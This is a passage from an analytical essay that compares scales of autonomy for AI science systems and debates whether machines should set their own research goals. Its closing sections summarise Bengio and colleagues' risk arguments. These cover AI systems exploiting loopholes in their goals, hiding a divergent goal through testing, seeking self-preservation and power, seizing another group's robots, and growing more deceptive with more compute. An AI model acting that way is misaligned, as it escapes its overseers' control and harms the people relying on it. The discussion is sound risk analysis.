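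The condition about domains keeps these systems below level 4. ScientistTwo's problems are labeled with fields from robotics to neuroscience, and The Agentic Scientist has worked on eight kinds of task, but all of this work consists of improving a program's performance on a benchmark, which mostly requires knowledge of machine learning. Mathematics is clearly a different domain. Claude has worked in both machine learning and mathematics, but with different software and different people directing it. To reach level 4, a single system would have to close the loop in both fields and choose some of its own questions, without anyone rebuilding it between fields.

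## Do other scales draw the lines in the same places?

On the six-level scale, Adam, A-Lab and The AI Scientist are all at level 3, and level 4 is empty. On other researchers' scales, each reaches level 4 or higher. Most of the disagreement is about what a level should measure rather than what the systems did.

### What people still have to supply

Takahashi reasons that automation is more valuable the less often and less directly people have to instruct it. He therefore bases the seven levels of his scale, 0 to 6, on what people must supply. The last column applies the scale to the glue machine.

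| Level | What the machine does | What people supply | Glue example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculates | A program | Averages the strength of ten joints |
| 1 | Searches for a solution by calculation alone | The options and a way to score them | Finds the cheapest recipe in a price list |
| 2 | Searches by running experiments | The options and a way to score them | Finds the strongest mixture |
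| 3 | Forms hypotheses of a fixed form and tests them | The form of the hypothesis, a way to build the first model, and a measure of how informative a result is | Tests which additives slow drying, using a model of drying that people designed |
| 4 | Forms hypotheses of any form | The subject and the measure of information | Proposes that an unseen film weakens the joint, and a way to detect it |
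| 5 | Plans the research | The research objective | Works out what it must learn to explain why joints fail |
| 6 | Sets its own objectives | Nothing | Chooses to study glue, or something else |

A Go program is at level 1 because it can work out the value of a move by computation alone. Nobody can know the strength of a new glue without making it, so a machine that searches for new glues is at level 2 because it has to run experiments. Takahashi's examples of level 2 include a robot at RIKEN, his research institute, that looked for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. The robot tested about 150 of about 300 million possible combinations of conditions and finished in months a job that had taken skilled specialists years.

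The loop is therefore already closed at Takahashi's level 2. He thinks level 3 is only a short step further, since a level 2 laboratory only has to add a model that it updates and software that uses the model to plan experiments. His example is a yeast system that King's group reported in 2019. It built a model of yeast's genes and chemistry from databases and publications, had a robot delete the gene whose state was most uncertain, and corrected the model with the results. People had chosen the kinds of equation in the model in advance. The robot could delete only certain genes and measured little besides growth.

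At level 4, the machine can add something to its model that was not on the list. Astronomers did this when they explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. Adam lacked this ability. Its model had no control mechanisms and it could not add one, so it could not get BCY1 right.

Level 5 includes testing any hypothesis that a person supplies. The scale ranks this above having a machine invent its own, which can be easier because the machine can stick to hypotheses it knows how to test. To test a person's hypothesis, it has to understand what the person meant, including anything they left vague.

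A machine that ran the full discovery cycle on glue alone could be anywhere from level 2 to level 5 on Takahashi's scale, but would still be at level 3 on the six-level one. Takahashi's scale is therefore better for describing progress among existing systems, most of which work in one domain. Up to level 3, people fix the form of the hypotheses, so they can at least read what the machine proposes, even if it is too complicated to grasp as a whole. From level 4 upwards, the machine may develop concepts of its own, and Takahashi warns that people might be unable to follow its explanations.

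### King's second scale

King's August 2026 scale runs from 0 to 5, like the six-level scale he helped to write, but several boundaries are in different places. A system that performs one bounded task is at level 1, even if it needs no help. AlphaFold 2 would therefore drop from level 2 to level 1. A level 2 system joins several tasks, but people still select among its proposals, carry information between steps or approve what it does. Robin fits this description well.

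Level 3 is again the closed loop, in which the system selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model. People define the question and the set of possible experiments. King doesn't require the system to ask questions or write up results until level 4, research-programme autonomy, where it formulates subsidiary questions and communicates its conclusions within a broad domain. At level 5 it identifies important problems, creates concepts and experimental methods, and needs nobody in the discovery process.

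This removes one difficulty with the six-level scale, on which a self-driving laboratory that never writes a report does not strictly complete the cycle. But it creates another, because software that tunes a neural network fits both level 1 and level 3. King's example of level 1 work includes optimising a specified function, which this software does, but the software also selects experiments, runs them and updates a model, which fits level 3.

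### Scales for particular laboratories

Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, proposes the BASE scale for large X-ray and neutron sources, where visiting scientists get the beam for perhaps 48 to 96 hours, too little time to train an AI agent on the spot. At level 0, people do everything. At level 1, the equipment follows a fixed script and carries on even if the sample has degraded. At level 2, it responds to a simple signal, for example by focusing itself. At level 3, the system interprets its measurements well enough to look for a scientifically important feature, such as a notch where a battery particle is likely to fail. At level 4, it plans work across many samples, subject to a human veto. At level 5, it forms hypotheses and revises physical models without people.

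Level 3 also has a speed requirement. Raw X-ray readings mean little until a computer has converted them into a picture of the sample, and it has to do this before the sample changes:

total delay ≤ *t* / κ

Here *t* is the time over which the sample changes noticeably, and κ is a safety factor, usually at least 10. Suppose a crack grows by 1 micrometre a second and the scientists want to see details of 0.1 micrometres. Then *t* is 0.1 seconds and, with κ at 10, the system has 0.01 seconds to measure, interpret and react. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a 10-gigabit network takes 0.08 seconds, so the system misses the limit and falls back to level 1. The level depends on the sample as well as the machine. If the crack grew a tenth as fast, the same equipment would have 0.1 seconds and could reach level 3, as long as the other steps took no more than 0.02 seconds.

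The A1 to A5 scale for laboratory robots rates how independently they do lab work and leaves out the science. Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz proposed it in *Science Robotics* in October 2024, in an article listed on UNC-Chapel Hill's *Laboratory Automation* page. Healthcare in Europe's *Turning labs into “discovery factories” with AI and robotics* defines the levels. An A1 robot does single tasks, such as moving liquids. An A2 robot does several steps in a row while people set up and supervise. An A3 robot manages a whole experiment but needs a person when something unexpected happens. An A4 robot sets up its own equipment and deals with unusual conditions itself. At A5, the machines also handle maintenance and safety.

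If a plate is dropped at midnight, a laboratory that waits for a technician is at A3 and one that clears up the mess itself is at A4, although both are at level 3 on the six-level scale. But an A4 robot could spend years repeating an experiment designed by people without choosing anything.

*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) ranks laboratories that many research groups might share. At level 3, scientists decide on the experiments and control the laboratory remotely through software. The closed loop is at level 4. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory would be at level 3 alone and at level 4 with GPT-5 choosing the mixtures. Level 5 adds forming hypotheses and interpreting results, which Fox and Martens say machines have done only in narrow domains. Adam formed hypotheses in 2009, so it is arguably a narrow level 5 system on this scale.

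### Scales from surveys

*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses four levels. Level 1 is an expert tool that answers one kind of question. Level 2 is an assistant that carries out defined stages of research towards a goal, but people supply the hypothesis. Level 3 is a partner that conducts the whole research cycle with minimal intervention. Level 4 is a future system that invents instruments, methods or theoretical frameworks. The six-level scale has no equivalent to this last level, since even a system at its own level 4 may use only standard experiments.

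*Autonomous Research Agents* puts a system at level 3 if it runs straight through from an idea to a report, and at level 4 if it uses its results to choose the next step. Unlike the six-level scale, the survey also distinguishes systems by what the feedback achieves. In seven of the nine level 4 systems, the feedback was mechanical. For example, a score triggered another run, or the program adjusted a constant.

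*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) has the strictest rule for closing a loop. An agent gets credit for a loop only if it completes the loop with no mandatory human decisions inside it. If Google's VERID agent can't run a plan until a researcher approves it, the experimental loop doesn't count, even if the researcher approves every plan. On the six-level scale, the loop still counts as closed if the approval is only for safety. The strict rule is easier to apply, because nobody has to judge why a reviewer rejected a plan, but it gives a laboratory a lower level for requiring safety approval.

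In the most recent proposal, *Autonomous scientific discovery* (4 December 2026), Guo, Di and colleagues link the stages of research to levels of autonomy, from assistants for single tasks to increasingly autonomous "machine scientists". They expect people to remain central to framing problems and judging results.

### The same machines on different scales

Tobias and Wahab use another scale, from 1 to 5. Level 3 systems can run at least one cycle alone and test hypotheses that people supply, and level 4 systems also revise the hypotheses. In the table, an asterisk marks a level inferred from a scale's definitions. The authors named at the head of each column assigned the other levels.

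| System | Six-level scale (Kramer and colleagues) | Takahashi | King, 2026 | Tobias and Wahab | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2 | 0* | 1* | 2* | 1* |
| Liverpool's mobile robot | 3* | 2 | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Adam | 3* | 3* | 3* | 4 | 3* |
| A-Lab | 3* | 2* | 3* | 4 | 2* |
| Robin | 2* | Up to 5* | 2* | 2* | 3 |
| The AI Scientist | 3* | 4, in machine learning only | 3* | Not applicable | 3* |

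AlphaFold 2 performs the difficult task of predicting protein structures without help, but it makes no decisions. It earns credit on scales that count completed tasks. Takahashi regards even a neural network that classifies images as carrying out an instruction, and by that reasoning AlphaFold 2 belongs at his level 0.

The mobile robot and Adam share a level on the six-level scale but not on Takahashi's or on Tobias and Wahab's. The robot only looked for a better catalyst, while Adam tested hypotheses about genes. Neither the six-level scale nor King's own puts these tasks on separate levels, so level 3 covers a very wide range. Tobias and Wahab give level 3 to a machine that improved the separation of chemical mixtures in 1982 and one that adjusted reaction yields in 1988.

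A-Lab's ratings differ the most between scales, because Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of BASE level 5. He describes its loop as independent of human supervision, roughly as its builders did. But BASE level 5 also requires a system to form hypotheses and revise physical models, whereas A-Lab looked for ways to make compounds that people had chosen. Le Houx also rates beamline software that chooses measurements to reduce its uncertainty at only "2+", although its loop resembles A-Lab's. Later in the article he calls level 5 "a theoretical horizon". He may mean only for national facilities, where he considers it too risky, but either way A-Lab is a poor example of level 5 and fits level 3 on the six-level scale much better.

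Robin's level depends on whether bench work counts. Wei and colleagues put it at their level 3, along with Coscientist, ChemCrow and Google's Co-Scientist, even though their definition says the system executes the experiments, so they seem to be grading the reasoning. Robin would reach Takahashi's level 5 if judged only by what people had to tell it, since people named a disease and Robin planned the research. But this placement is generous, because Takahashi wrote his definitions for machines that also carry out the plan.

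Takahashi's level 4 rating for The AI Scientist depends on its subject, machine learning. The system writes its ideas in ordinary language, without a preset form, and tests them in a closed loop. But a hypothesis in machine learning is often just a proposed change to a program that should raise a score, and a language model can turn that into code. Takahashi compares the gap between this and experimental science in general to the gap between his level 1, searching inside a computer, and level 2, searching in the world. The six-level scale has no higher level for free-form hypotheses, so the system stays at level 3 on that scale.

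### One number for several quantities

Engineers debated levels of automation long before anyone applied them to laboratories. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at the highest level it acts without consulting anybody. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a system needs a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Robin would score high on the first three and zero on the fourth, which a single number can't show.

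The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, went further in 2012 and recommended giving up the debate over levels of autonomy. It objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together. The objection applies to laboratories too. GPT-5's results with Ginkgo improved after staff repaired the stock solutions and gave the model new tools, but the label "level 3" doesn't describe either change.

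King proposes keeping one number for autonomy and reporting six other things beside it: capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. For the Ginkgo project, capability would be producing a protein at a cost 40 per cent lower than the best published recipe allowed. Generality would be a single task, and scale would be 480 plates. Reliability would include the two plates with serious design errors. Significance and risk are harder to state, but a reader would still learn far more from the other four than from the autonomy level alone.

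People most often confuse autonomy with capability. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues (2023), links higher autonomy to progress in general ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Feng and colleagues (2025) that autonomy is a design choice, which evaluators should measure by how much user involvement an agent requires. Takahashi points out that an artificial cell could in principle reach his level 6 if it built its own representation of its surroundings by trial and error, even if it reasoned far less well than a person.

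Takahashi's scale also leaves out the difficulty of the problem. He expects that machines may reach level 4 early on trivial problems and remain at level 2 on complex ones. Leaving out difficulty keeps the definitions simple, but two systems at the same level may have little in common, so a level is informative only if the problem is also specified.

King's list does not deal with Robin, whose autonomy is uneven. Tobias and Wahab describe a scale by Tom and colleagues that scores software and hardware separately, each from 0 to 3. Software scores 0 if people choose the experiments, 1 if a computer chooses them for one cycle, 2 if it does so over several cycles, and 3 if it also decides the range of options to search. Hardware scores 0 for manual work, 1 for a single automated task, 2 for an automated workflow, and 3 if people only restock, reset and maintain the machines.

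Tom and colleagues combine the two scores into one level, which loses much of what they measured. When neither score is above 2, the level is their sum. In the thrombin study, an algorithm chose the molecules for 20 rounds and chemists made them by hand, which scores 2 for software and 0 for hardware. A robot that works through a list of compounds written by people scores 0 for software and 2 for hardware. Both are at level 2, so the level doesn't show whether the thinking or the labour was automated. It would be better to report both scores. Tobias and Wahab consider the software score more important for science, since robots rarely do anything that a person could not do by hand.

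Some teams rate each task separately. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on building an AI model for mathematics and search, nine of the main contributors rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task. The levels ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, and the team concluded that a single level would describe the whole project less well than separate ones.

Averages can mislead even when the ratings are sound. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. In a hypothetical company with ten lines of research of ten tasks each, AI might lead 26 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks are spread evenly, people lead most of the work in every line, but if they are concentrated, AI leads every task in two lines, and the loop may be closed in both without anyone outside the company noticing. The paper therefore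 recommends that companies report a level for each kind of task and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

### What a rough order is good for

Takahashi admits the number and order of the levels between the two extremes are partly arbitrary, and says the choice should depend on what the scale is for. His scale is a road map, so he matches each level with the basic problem researchers have to solve to reach it. The problem is how to represent knowledge for level 3, how to connect raw measurements to concepts for level 4, and how to understand meaning for level 5. A funder can use this list without believing that the steps are equal or that every system will reach the levels in order.

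*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan drawn up by a network of researchers, argues for a scale with only three levels: tool, analyst and scientist. It says the scale is useful in practice because people can assign a system or a milestone to a particular level instead of calling the whole enterprise autonomous. Le Houx makes a similar argument about contracts. A facility director who orders an "autonomous beamline" may get almost anything, but one who orders BASE level 3 within stated operating limits can check on delivery that the system meets it.

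One reason to have several scales is that different decisions need different ones. A safety officer who wants to know whether a laboratory can run overnight needs its A-level. The six-level scale is better for comparing how much of the discovery cycle machines now complete, as long as the comparison names the domain.

Fox and Martens say their levels do not rank laboratories by maturity, and that a well-run level 2 system may be worth more to a shared facility than a fragile level 4 prototype. They recommend level 2 and level 3 laboratories for general use, because many groups need the same standard procedures. They would reserve self-driving laboratories for specialised centres or groups of institutions, because a machine built to pursue one objective is hard to share fairly among people with different objectives.

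## Does goal-setting mark the boundary of high automation?

Researchers disagree about where a machine that chooses its own objectives belongs on a scale of autonomy. Kramer and colleagues require a "limited ability" to set goals at level 4, high automation. King's 2026 scale requires a machine at that level only to generate subsidiary questions, and leaves choosing important problems to level 5. Takahashi puts machines that choose their own objectives at the top, above those that can plan and carry out a whole project once given an aim.

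Kramer and colleagues give no reason for their choice, and other parts of their survey fit it poorly. They list designing novel experiments, working with laboratory robotics, and forming completely new hypotheses and theories among the main limitations of today's AI scientists, but they don't list choosing goals. They also want autonomous systems to report findings in the formalisms that scientists use, partly so that people can step in and provide "goals and values". A system could do this without goals of its own.

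### Reasons to draw the line at goals

Choosing the question is a large part of science. King and Zenil list four abilities a machine would need to succeed at the Nobel Turing Challenge, the first of which is choosing its research goals strategically. Zenil and colleagues describe small research cycles, each testing hypotheses about one problem, inside a larger cycle that belongs to a whole field and its community of scientists. The larger cycle supplies the questions for the small ones. Small cycles are easier to automate because they are better defined, whereas human curiosity, human needs and the field's history drive the larger one.

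In this picture, a level 3 machine runs a small cycle, and a machine that sets goals has begun to take part in the larger one. This change in what the machine does is the best reason to put a boundary here. But other changes are just as large, such as designing new types of experiment, which level 4 does not require.

Another reason is that a system looks like a mere optimiser if people have given it both an objective and a space to search. If a company tells the glue machine to find the strongest of a fixed set of mixtures, the machine can't find a stronger one outside that set. Zenil and colleagues observe that AI's successes in games and in problems such as protein folding came from picking problems with a well-defined measure of performance. It seems that a machine would escape these limits by choosing its own goals.

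However, the comparison does not separate the objective from the search space. Suppose the company keeps the objective of stronger glue but removes every limit on how the machine may pursue it. The machine proposes that an unseen film weakens the joint, builds an instrument to detect the film and rewrites its theory of drying. Few people would call it a mere optimiser, even though it did not choose its objective. Now suppose the company instead gives the machine a list of forty subjects and a formula for how interesting each one is. The machine chooses its own subject, but it does so by optimising the company's formula.

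The fixed search space therefore matters more than the fixed objective. Freedom to study a different enzyme would not have prevented Adam's mistake about the gene BCY1. As King puts it, "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." He expects higher autonomy to require systems that can change how they represent a problem, invent new experimental actions and recognise when an instrument is inadequate. Any of these abilities would mark the boundary of high automation at least as well as goal-setting does.

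A system pursuing a goal that people set can also produce results they neither expected nor understand. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe software that designs gravitational-wave detectors, extremely sensitive instruments that hundreds of researchers have developed over 20 to 30 years. People set the aim of greater sensitivity, and the software found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be better. After half a year of analysis, Krenn's team could calculate that the designs worked but could not explain why. This success reflects the software's capability but does not raise its level of autonomy.

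Zenil and colleagues go further than the other advocates of goal-setting and want "open-ended algorithms able to set their own goals", guided by earlier experiments. But they are describing the machines they think are most worth building, and that doesn't determine where a level of automation should begin. They also offer an alternative in which people run the larger cycle and machines run the smaller ones.

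### The destination argument

A fully driverless car still needs a passenger to tell it where to go. Takahashi himself notes that cruise control is useful and that a car needing only a destination is more useful. If a car can be fully automated without choosing its destination, it is odd to require that a laboratory choose its objective before it counts as even highly automated.

The best reply is that choosing a question is part of science, since the discovery cycle starts with asking one, whereas the driving standard J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. A scientist who is given a question skips the first step of the research, while a taxi driver who is given an address still does all of the driving.

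This reply is only partly successful, because a system can choose smaller questions while pursuing an objective it was given. A self-driving car on its way to a distant city may decide to charge its battery in one town and avoid a closed bridge in another. Similarly, a laboratory machine looking for an electrolyte that charges in the cold may decide to find out why two mixtures age at different rates. The comparison with cars therefore counts against requiring level 4 systems to choose their own objectives, but not against requiring them to choose their own subsidiary questions.

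Takahashi discusses an extreme case from fiction, Satoshi Hase's novel *BEATLESS*, in which AI systems far beyond human ability make inventions that people cannot understand, yet are designed to obey their owners absolutely. He places these systems at level 5 of his seven-level scale, or suggests they could be level 6 systems that people deliberately keep at level 5.

The place of highly capable machines that follow their owners' instructions on the six-level scale depends on what "limited" means. If level 4 requires a system to choose its own research objectives, these machines are at level 3, along with a robot that adjusts the salt in a mixture. A definition that groups them together draws the line in the wrong place. If generating subsidiary questions is enough, the machines reach level 4, because they would generate many while carrying out their instructions.

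### Is spontaneity a kind of autonomy?

Takahashi distinguishes autonomy from spontaneity, the ability to generate goals that nobody programmed, but adds that spontaneity can also be seen as autonomy extended to choosing one's own purposes. He puts spontaneity at the top of his scale, which is where it belongs if it is an extension of autonomy. If it is a separate property, it needs its own measure.

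Existing systems are a reason to measure spontaneity separately from autonomy. GPT-5 closed the loop with Ginkgo's robots but never changed its objective. Robin generated a question of its own but needed people to run every experiment. GPT-5 thus had more autonomy but less spontaneity than Robin, though Robin's spontaneity was modest. A scale that puts spontaneity at its top level cannot record Robin's, because Robin does not meet the requirements of the lower levels.

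It is also unclear how special spontaneity is. Kramer and colleagues report that the researchers behind BACON, an early program that looked for laws in data, regarded all scientific discovery as problem solving, including the search for new problems. If this view is right, a machine finds a goal much as it finds a hypothesis, by searching through possibilities and judging them against some standard. The important question is then where the standard came from. Lenat wrote AM's standards himself. With a language model, no programmer wrote down what makes a question interesting, so its goals may count as spontaneous under Takahashi's definition, even though people wrote most of the text it learned from.

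A simple system can have its own goals without discovering anything. Takahashi accepts that an artificial cell could reach his level 6. Krenn and Champion describe programs that play computer games and earn a reward for actions whose consequences they cannot yet predict. These programs learn to play many games without using the score or being told to finish a game level, but they are not doing science.

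Defenders of the boundary can answer that, on the six-level scale, goal-setting counts only after a system has closed the loop in several domains, which excludes both the cell and the game player. King also accepts that a system at his level 5 might produce trivial or incorrect work, so reaching that level doesn't guarantee good science.

A random choice of goals is a harder case. Suppose the company with the glue machine and the seedling chamber gives its software a list of a thousand topics and a random number generator. Every January the software picks a topic and studies it competently. It appears to be at level 4, because nobody gave it that objective and it works in several domains. But it has no more initiative than it had before it got the generator.

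A loop is closed if a different result would have changed the next experiment. Similarly, a system meaningfully sets its own goals if different findings would have changed its objective, or at least its subsidiary questions. The random number generator fails this test. The electrolyte machine passes if it began to study ageing because two mixtures that conducted equally well aged differently. AM also passes, because its discoveries changed the priorities on its agenda.

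### Assigned problems and vague boundaries

Human scientists also work on problems that other people chose. Doctoral students often take a topic from a supervisor, and an industrial chemist may receive a target from a manager. Even senior researchers do not choose in isolation. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists peers' opinions, news articles and funding announcements among the things people draw on when looking for a research question. Few people would reach level 4 if it required setting goals without anyone else's influence.

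But the chemist could have told her manager that the target was a mistake, suggested a better one or resigned. The six-level scale requires an *ability* to set goals, and people can have an ability they seldom use. This is a good reply, but it makes the condition hard to check, because a machine's builders would have to withhold the objective to find out whether it could choose one.

A machine can also help solve a famous problem that it did not choose, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis. Because the levels measure autonomy rather than achievement, this is not a strong objection to them, but it shows that work at a low level can still be important.

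The hardest objection to answer is that narrow and broad goals differ only by degree, so any dividing line is partly a convention. Takahashi admits that this is true of the middle levels of his own scale. The history of the six-level scale supports his point, because the 2023 version did not require goal-setting at level 4.

A conventional boundary can still be useful when the underlying change is gradual. King's division between subsidiary questions and important problems provides one, and it is easier to apply than the word "limited" because an observer can compare the objective that people wrote down with the questions the machine went on to study. If every question serves that objective, the machine has stayed within King's level 4. Some cases will remain doubtful, such as a machine told only to "do something useful in chemistry".

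King's arrangement is the best of the three because it gives a machine credit for asking questions within a project, as the comparison with cars suggests a scale should, and reserves the choice of the project itself for the top level. Takahashi's scale also reserves that choice for the top level. Kramer and colleagues' definition is compatible with both scales if "limited" means subsidiary questions. On that reading, choosing research objectives marks the boundary of full automation rather than high automation.

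### Should machines choose what to study?

Whether anyone should build machines that set research goals is a separate question from where a scale should place goal-setting. Musslick and colleagues consider both what automation can do and what it should do. They point out that finding a research question involves weighing the needs of society and the interests of the scientific community. They accept that AI can search large bodies of literature for gaps worth filling. But which gaps are worth filling depends on changing human circumstances, so "it can be argued" that people should always be involved. They conclude that fully automating this work might be undesirable as well as impractical.

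The argument shows that values enter into the choice of a question, but not that people must come up with the question. For example, a machine could propose ten studies, and a panel of people could choose two to fund. The panel would apply human values, and the machine would contribute ideas the panel might not have had.

How well this works depends on how carefully the panel reads. Musslick and colleagues describe a "paradox of automation", in which human oversight becomes more vital as an automated system becomes more efficient. People step in less often, but each decision matters more because an uncaught error can cause a chain of others. They mention allocating research funds as one task where this may apply. If the panel had an afternoon to judge two hundred proposals, it would not really be making the decisions.

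Krenn and Champion expect people to remain "strategic leaders" who set the grand directions and allocate resources, even if artificial scientists come to explore the world without human input. Control over resources may last longer than control over directions, because a machine free to choose any question but funded only for battery research would still study batteries.

Krenn and Champion's own work also shows how hard it is to judge machine-made goals. For their SciMuse project, they asked more than a hundred research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. They have collected ratings of more than four thousand ideas but still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Without such an explanation, nobody can write the standard down for a machine, and it is hard to tell whether a machine has learned the standard from examples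 or something that merely resembles it.

### Questions that people would not ask

The main argument for letting machines set goals, which Zenil and colleagues share, is that people may be choosing them badly. King and Zenil suggest that a machine able to explore the full range of hypotheses might show that scientists have explored only a small part of it and missed discoveries that would benefit society. They concede that the areas people have explored may instead be the only ones relevant to human problems. No evidence yet favours either possibility, because nobody has run the comparison.

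Psychology offers one reason to expect gaps in the questions scientists pursue. Krenn and Champion describe a standard account in which people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel able to understand it. If this is right, scientists will tend to avoid questions whose answers they expect to find incomprehensible. A machine with more memory and speed might pursue those questions.

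But those are also the answers people would have the most trouble using or checking. Takahashi, like Krenn and Champion, discusses a short story that Ted Chiang published in *Nature* in 2000. In the story, beings with superior minds have taken over original research, and human scientists spend their careers interpreting the results. Krenn and Champion think science is close to entering such a world, and that the unexplained detector designs are an early example. They propose building AI teachers that explain new concepts at a level people can follow. If people need such teachers to understand answers to their own questions, they will need them even more for answers to questions that machines chose.

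Machines may also have blind spots. Krenn and Champion warn that hidden biases in a system's design, or badly chosen objectives, could lead it to leave whole areas unexplored. Musslick and colleagues add that human scientists choose projects partly from personal experience, and that differences between people lead to more varied ideas. If a thousand laboratories let copies of the same model choose their goals, they might together explore less than a thousand people would. Ross King co-wrote both the Musslick and Zenil papers, so the two positions may be less opposed than they seem. People could set the direction of most research and still let machines choose some questions.

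### Levels that nobody should aim for

The large X-ray and neutron facilities for which Le Houx designed the BASE scale have little such room. Le Houx defines full autonomy as BASE level 5 but advises shared national facilities against it, calling it "an unacceptable operational risk". A failure at an experimental station there is very costly, and experiments vary greatly between visitors. He therefore considers unconstrained, curiosity-driven discovery impractical at these facilities.

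He recommends levels 3 and 4 instead. A level 3 system returns control to people when the data fall outside the range its model can handle, and at level 4 people keep a veto. Even level 4 requires caution, because the system's behaviour is no longer fully predictable. If it drove a motor past its safe limit, whoever had certified its logic could be partly liable. Le Houx therefore wants a rigorous safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, before anyone deploys it. A visiting scientist with 48 hours of access would also have reason to complain of unfairness if the machine spent ten of them on a different problem that it rated as more interesting.

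A level can therefore be well defined and still be a bad target, at least in some settings. Le Houx accepts that chemistry and microscopy laboratories that own their equipment aim for full autonomy, since the owner bears the consequences of a failure and decides how much risk to take.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise broader objections to machines with goals. Their main concern is agency, meaning acting on the world to achieve goals. People find it hard to specify a goal without loopholes, and a capable system may exploit them. A system may also learn a different goal from the intended one and behave well in every test before the difference appears. Even a harmless-looking goal can give a system reasons to preserve itself and gain power, since both help with almost any task.

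A level 4 machine that can ask why two mixtures age differently can presumably also work out that it would finish sooner if it took over another group's robots. Taking over the robots would be a subsidiary goal of the kind that worries Bengio and colleagues. Such goals, like subsidiary questions, can arise while the machine pursues an objective that people chose, so having people choose the objective does not remove the danger. Bengio and colleagues also suggest ways to make agents safer, such as confining their knowledge to one field, narrowing the range of actions open to them and letting them plan only a short way ahead. Level 4 requires a system to work in several domains, so a laboratory aiming for it would have to give up confining the system's knowledge to one field.

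Their alternative is a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories to explain data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would express uncertainty as probabilities. A chemist might ask how likely it is that a certain solvent makes an electrolyte too thick in the cold, then ask which experiment would best test the idea. Bengio and colleagues argue that neither forming hypotheses nor designing good experiments requires human-like agency.

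Bengio and colleagues propose several safeguards to keep the system from developing agency. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, which would reduce its incentive to influence events. It could also make predictions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect, to address the problem of self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. They expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training would have a single best solution and more computing would bring it closer to that solution. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

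The proposal is a research plan, supported by argument rather than tests of a working system. It is still fairly clear that a Scientist AI could not be above level 2 on the six-level scale, however good its theories were, because it would form hypotheses and design experiments but not run them. This limit is deliberate, and moving the system up the scale would remove the feature meant to make it safe.

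Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI as a tool for human scientists, so people would still decide which questions to put to it. But a laboratory could automate that choice without altering the Scientist AI. If the laboratory's software queried it for the most informative experiment, had robots carry the experiment out and returned the results, the combined system would be a closed loop. The safety of that system would depend partly on the software and the robots, which a safety case for the Scientist AI alone would not cover.
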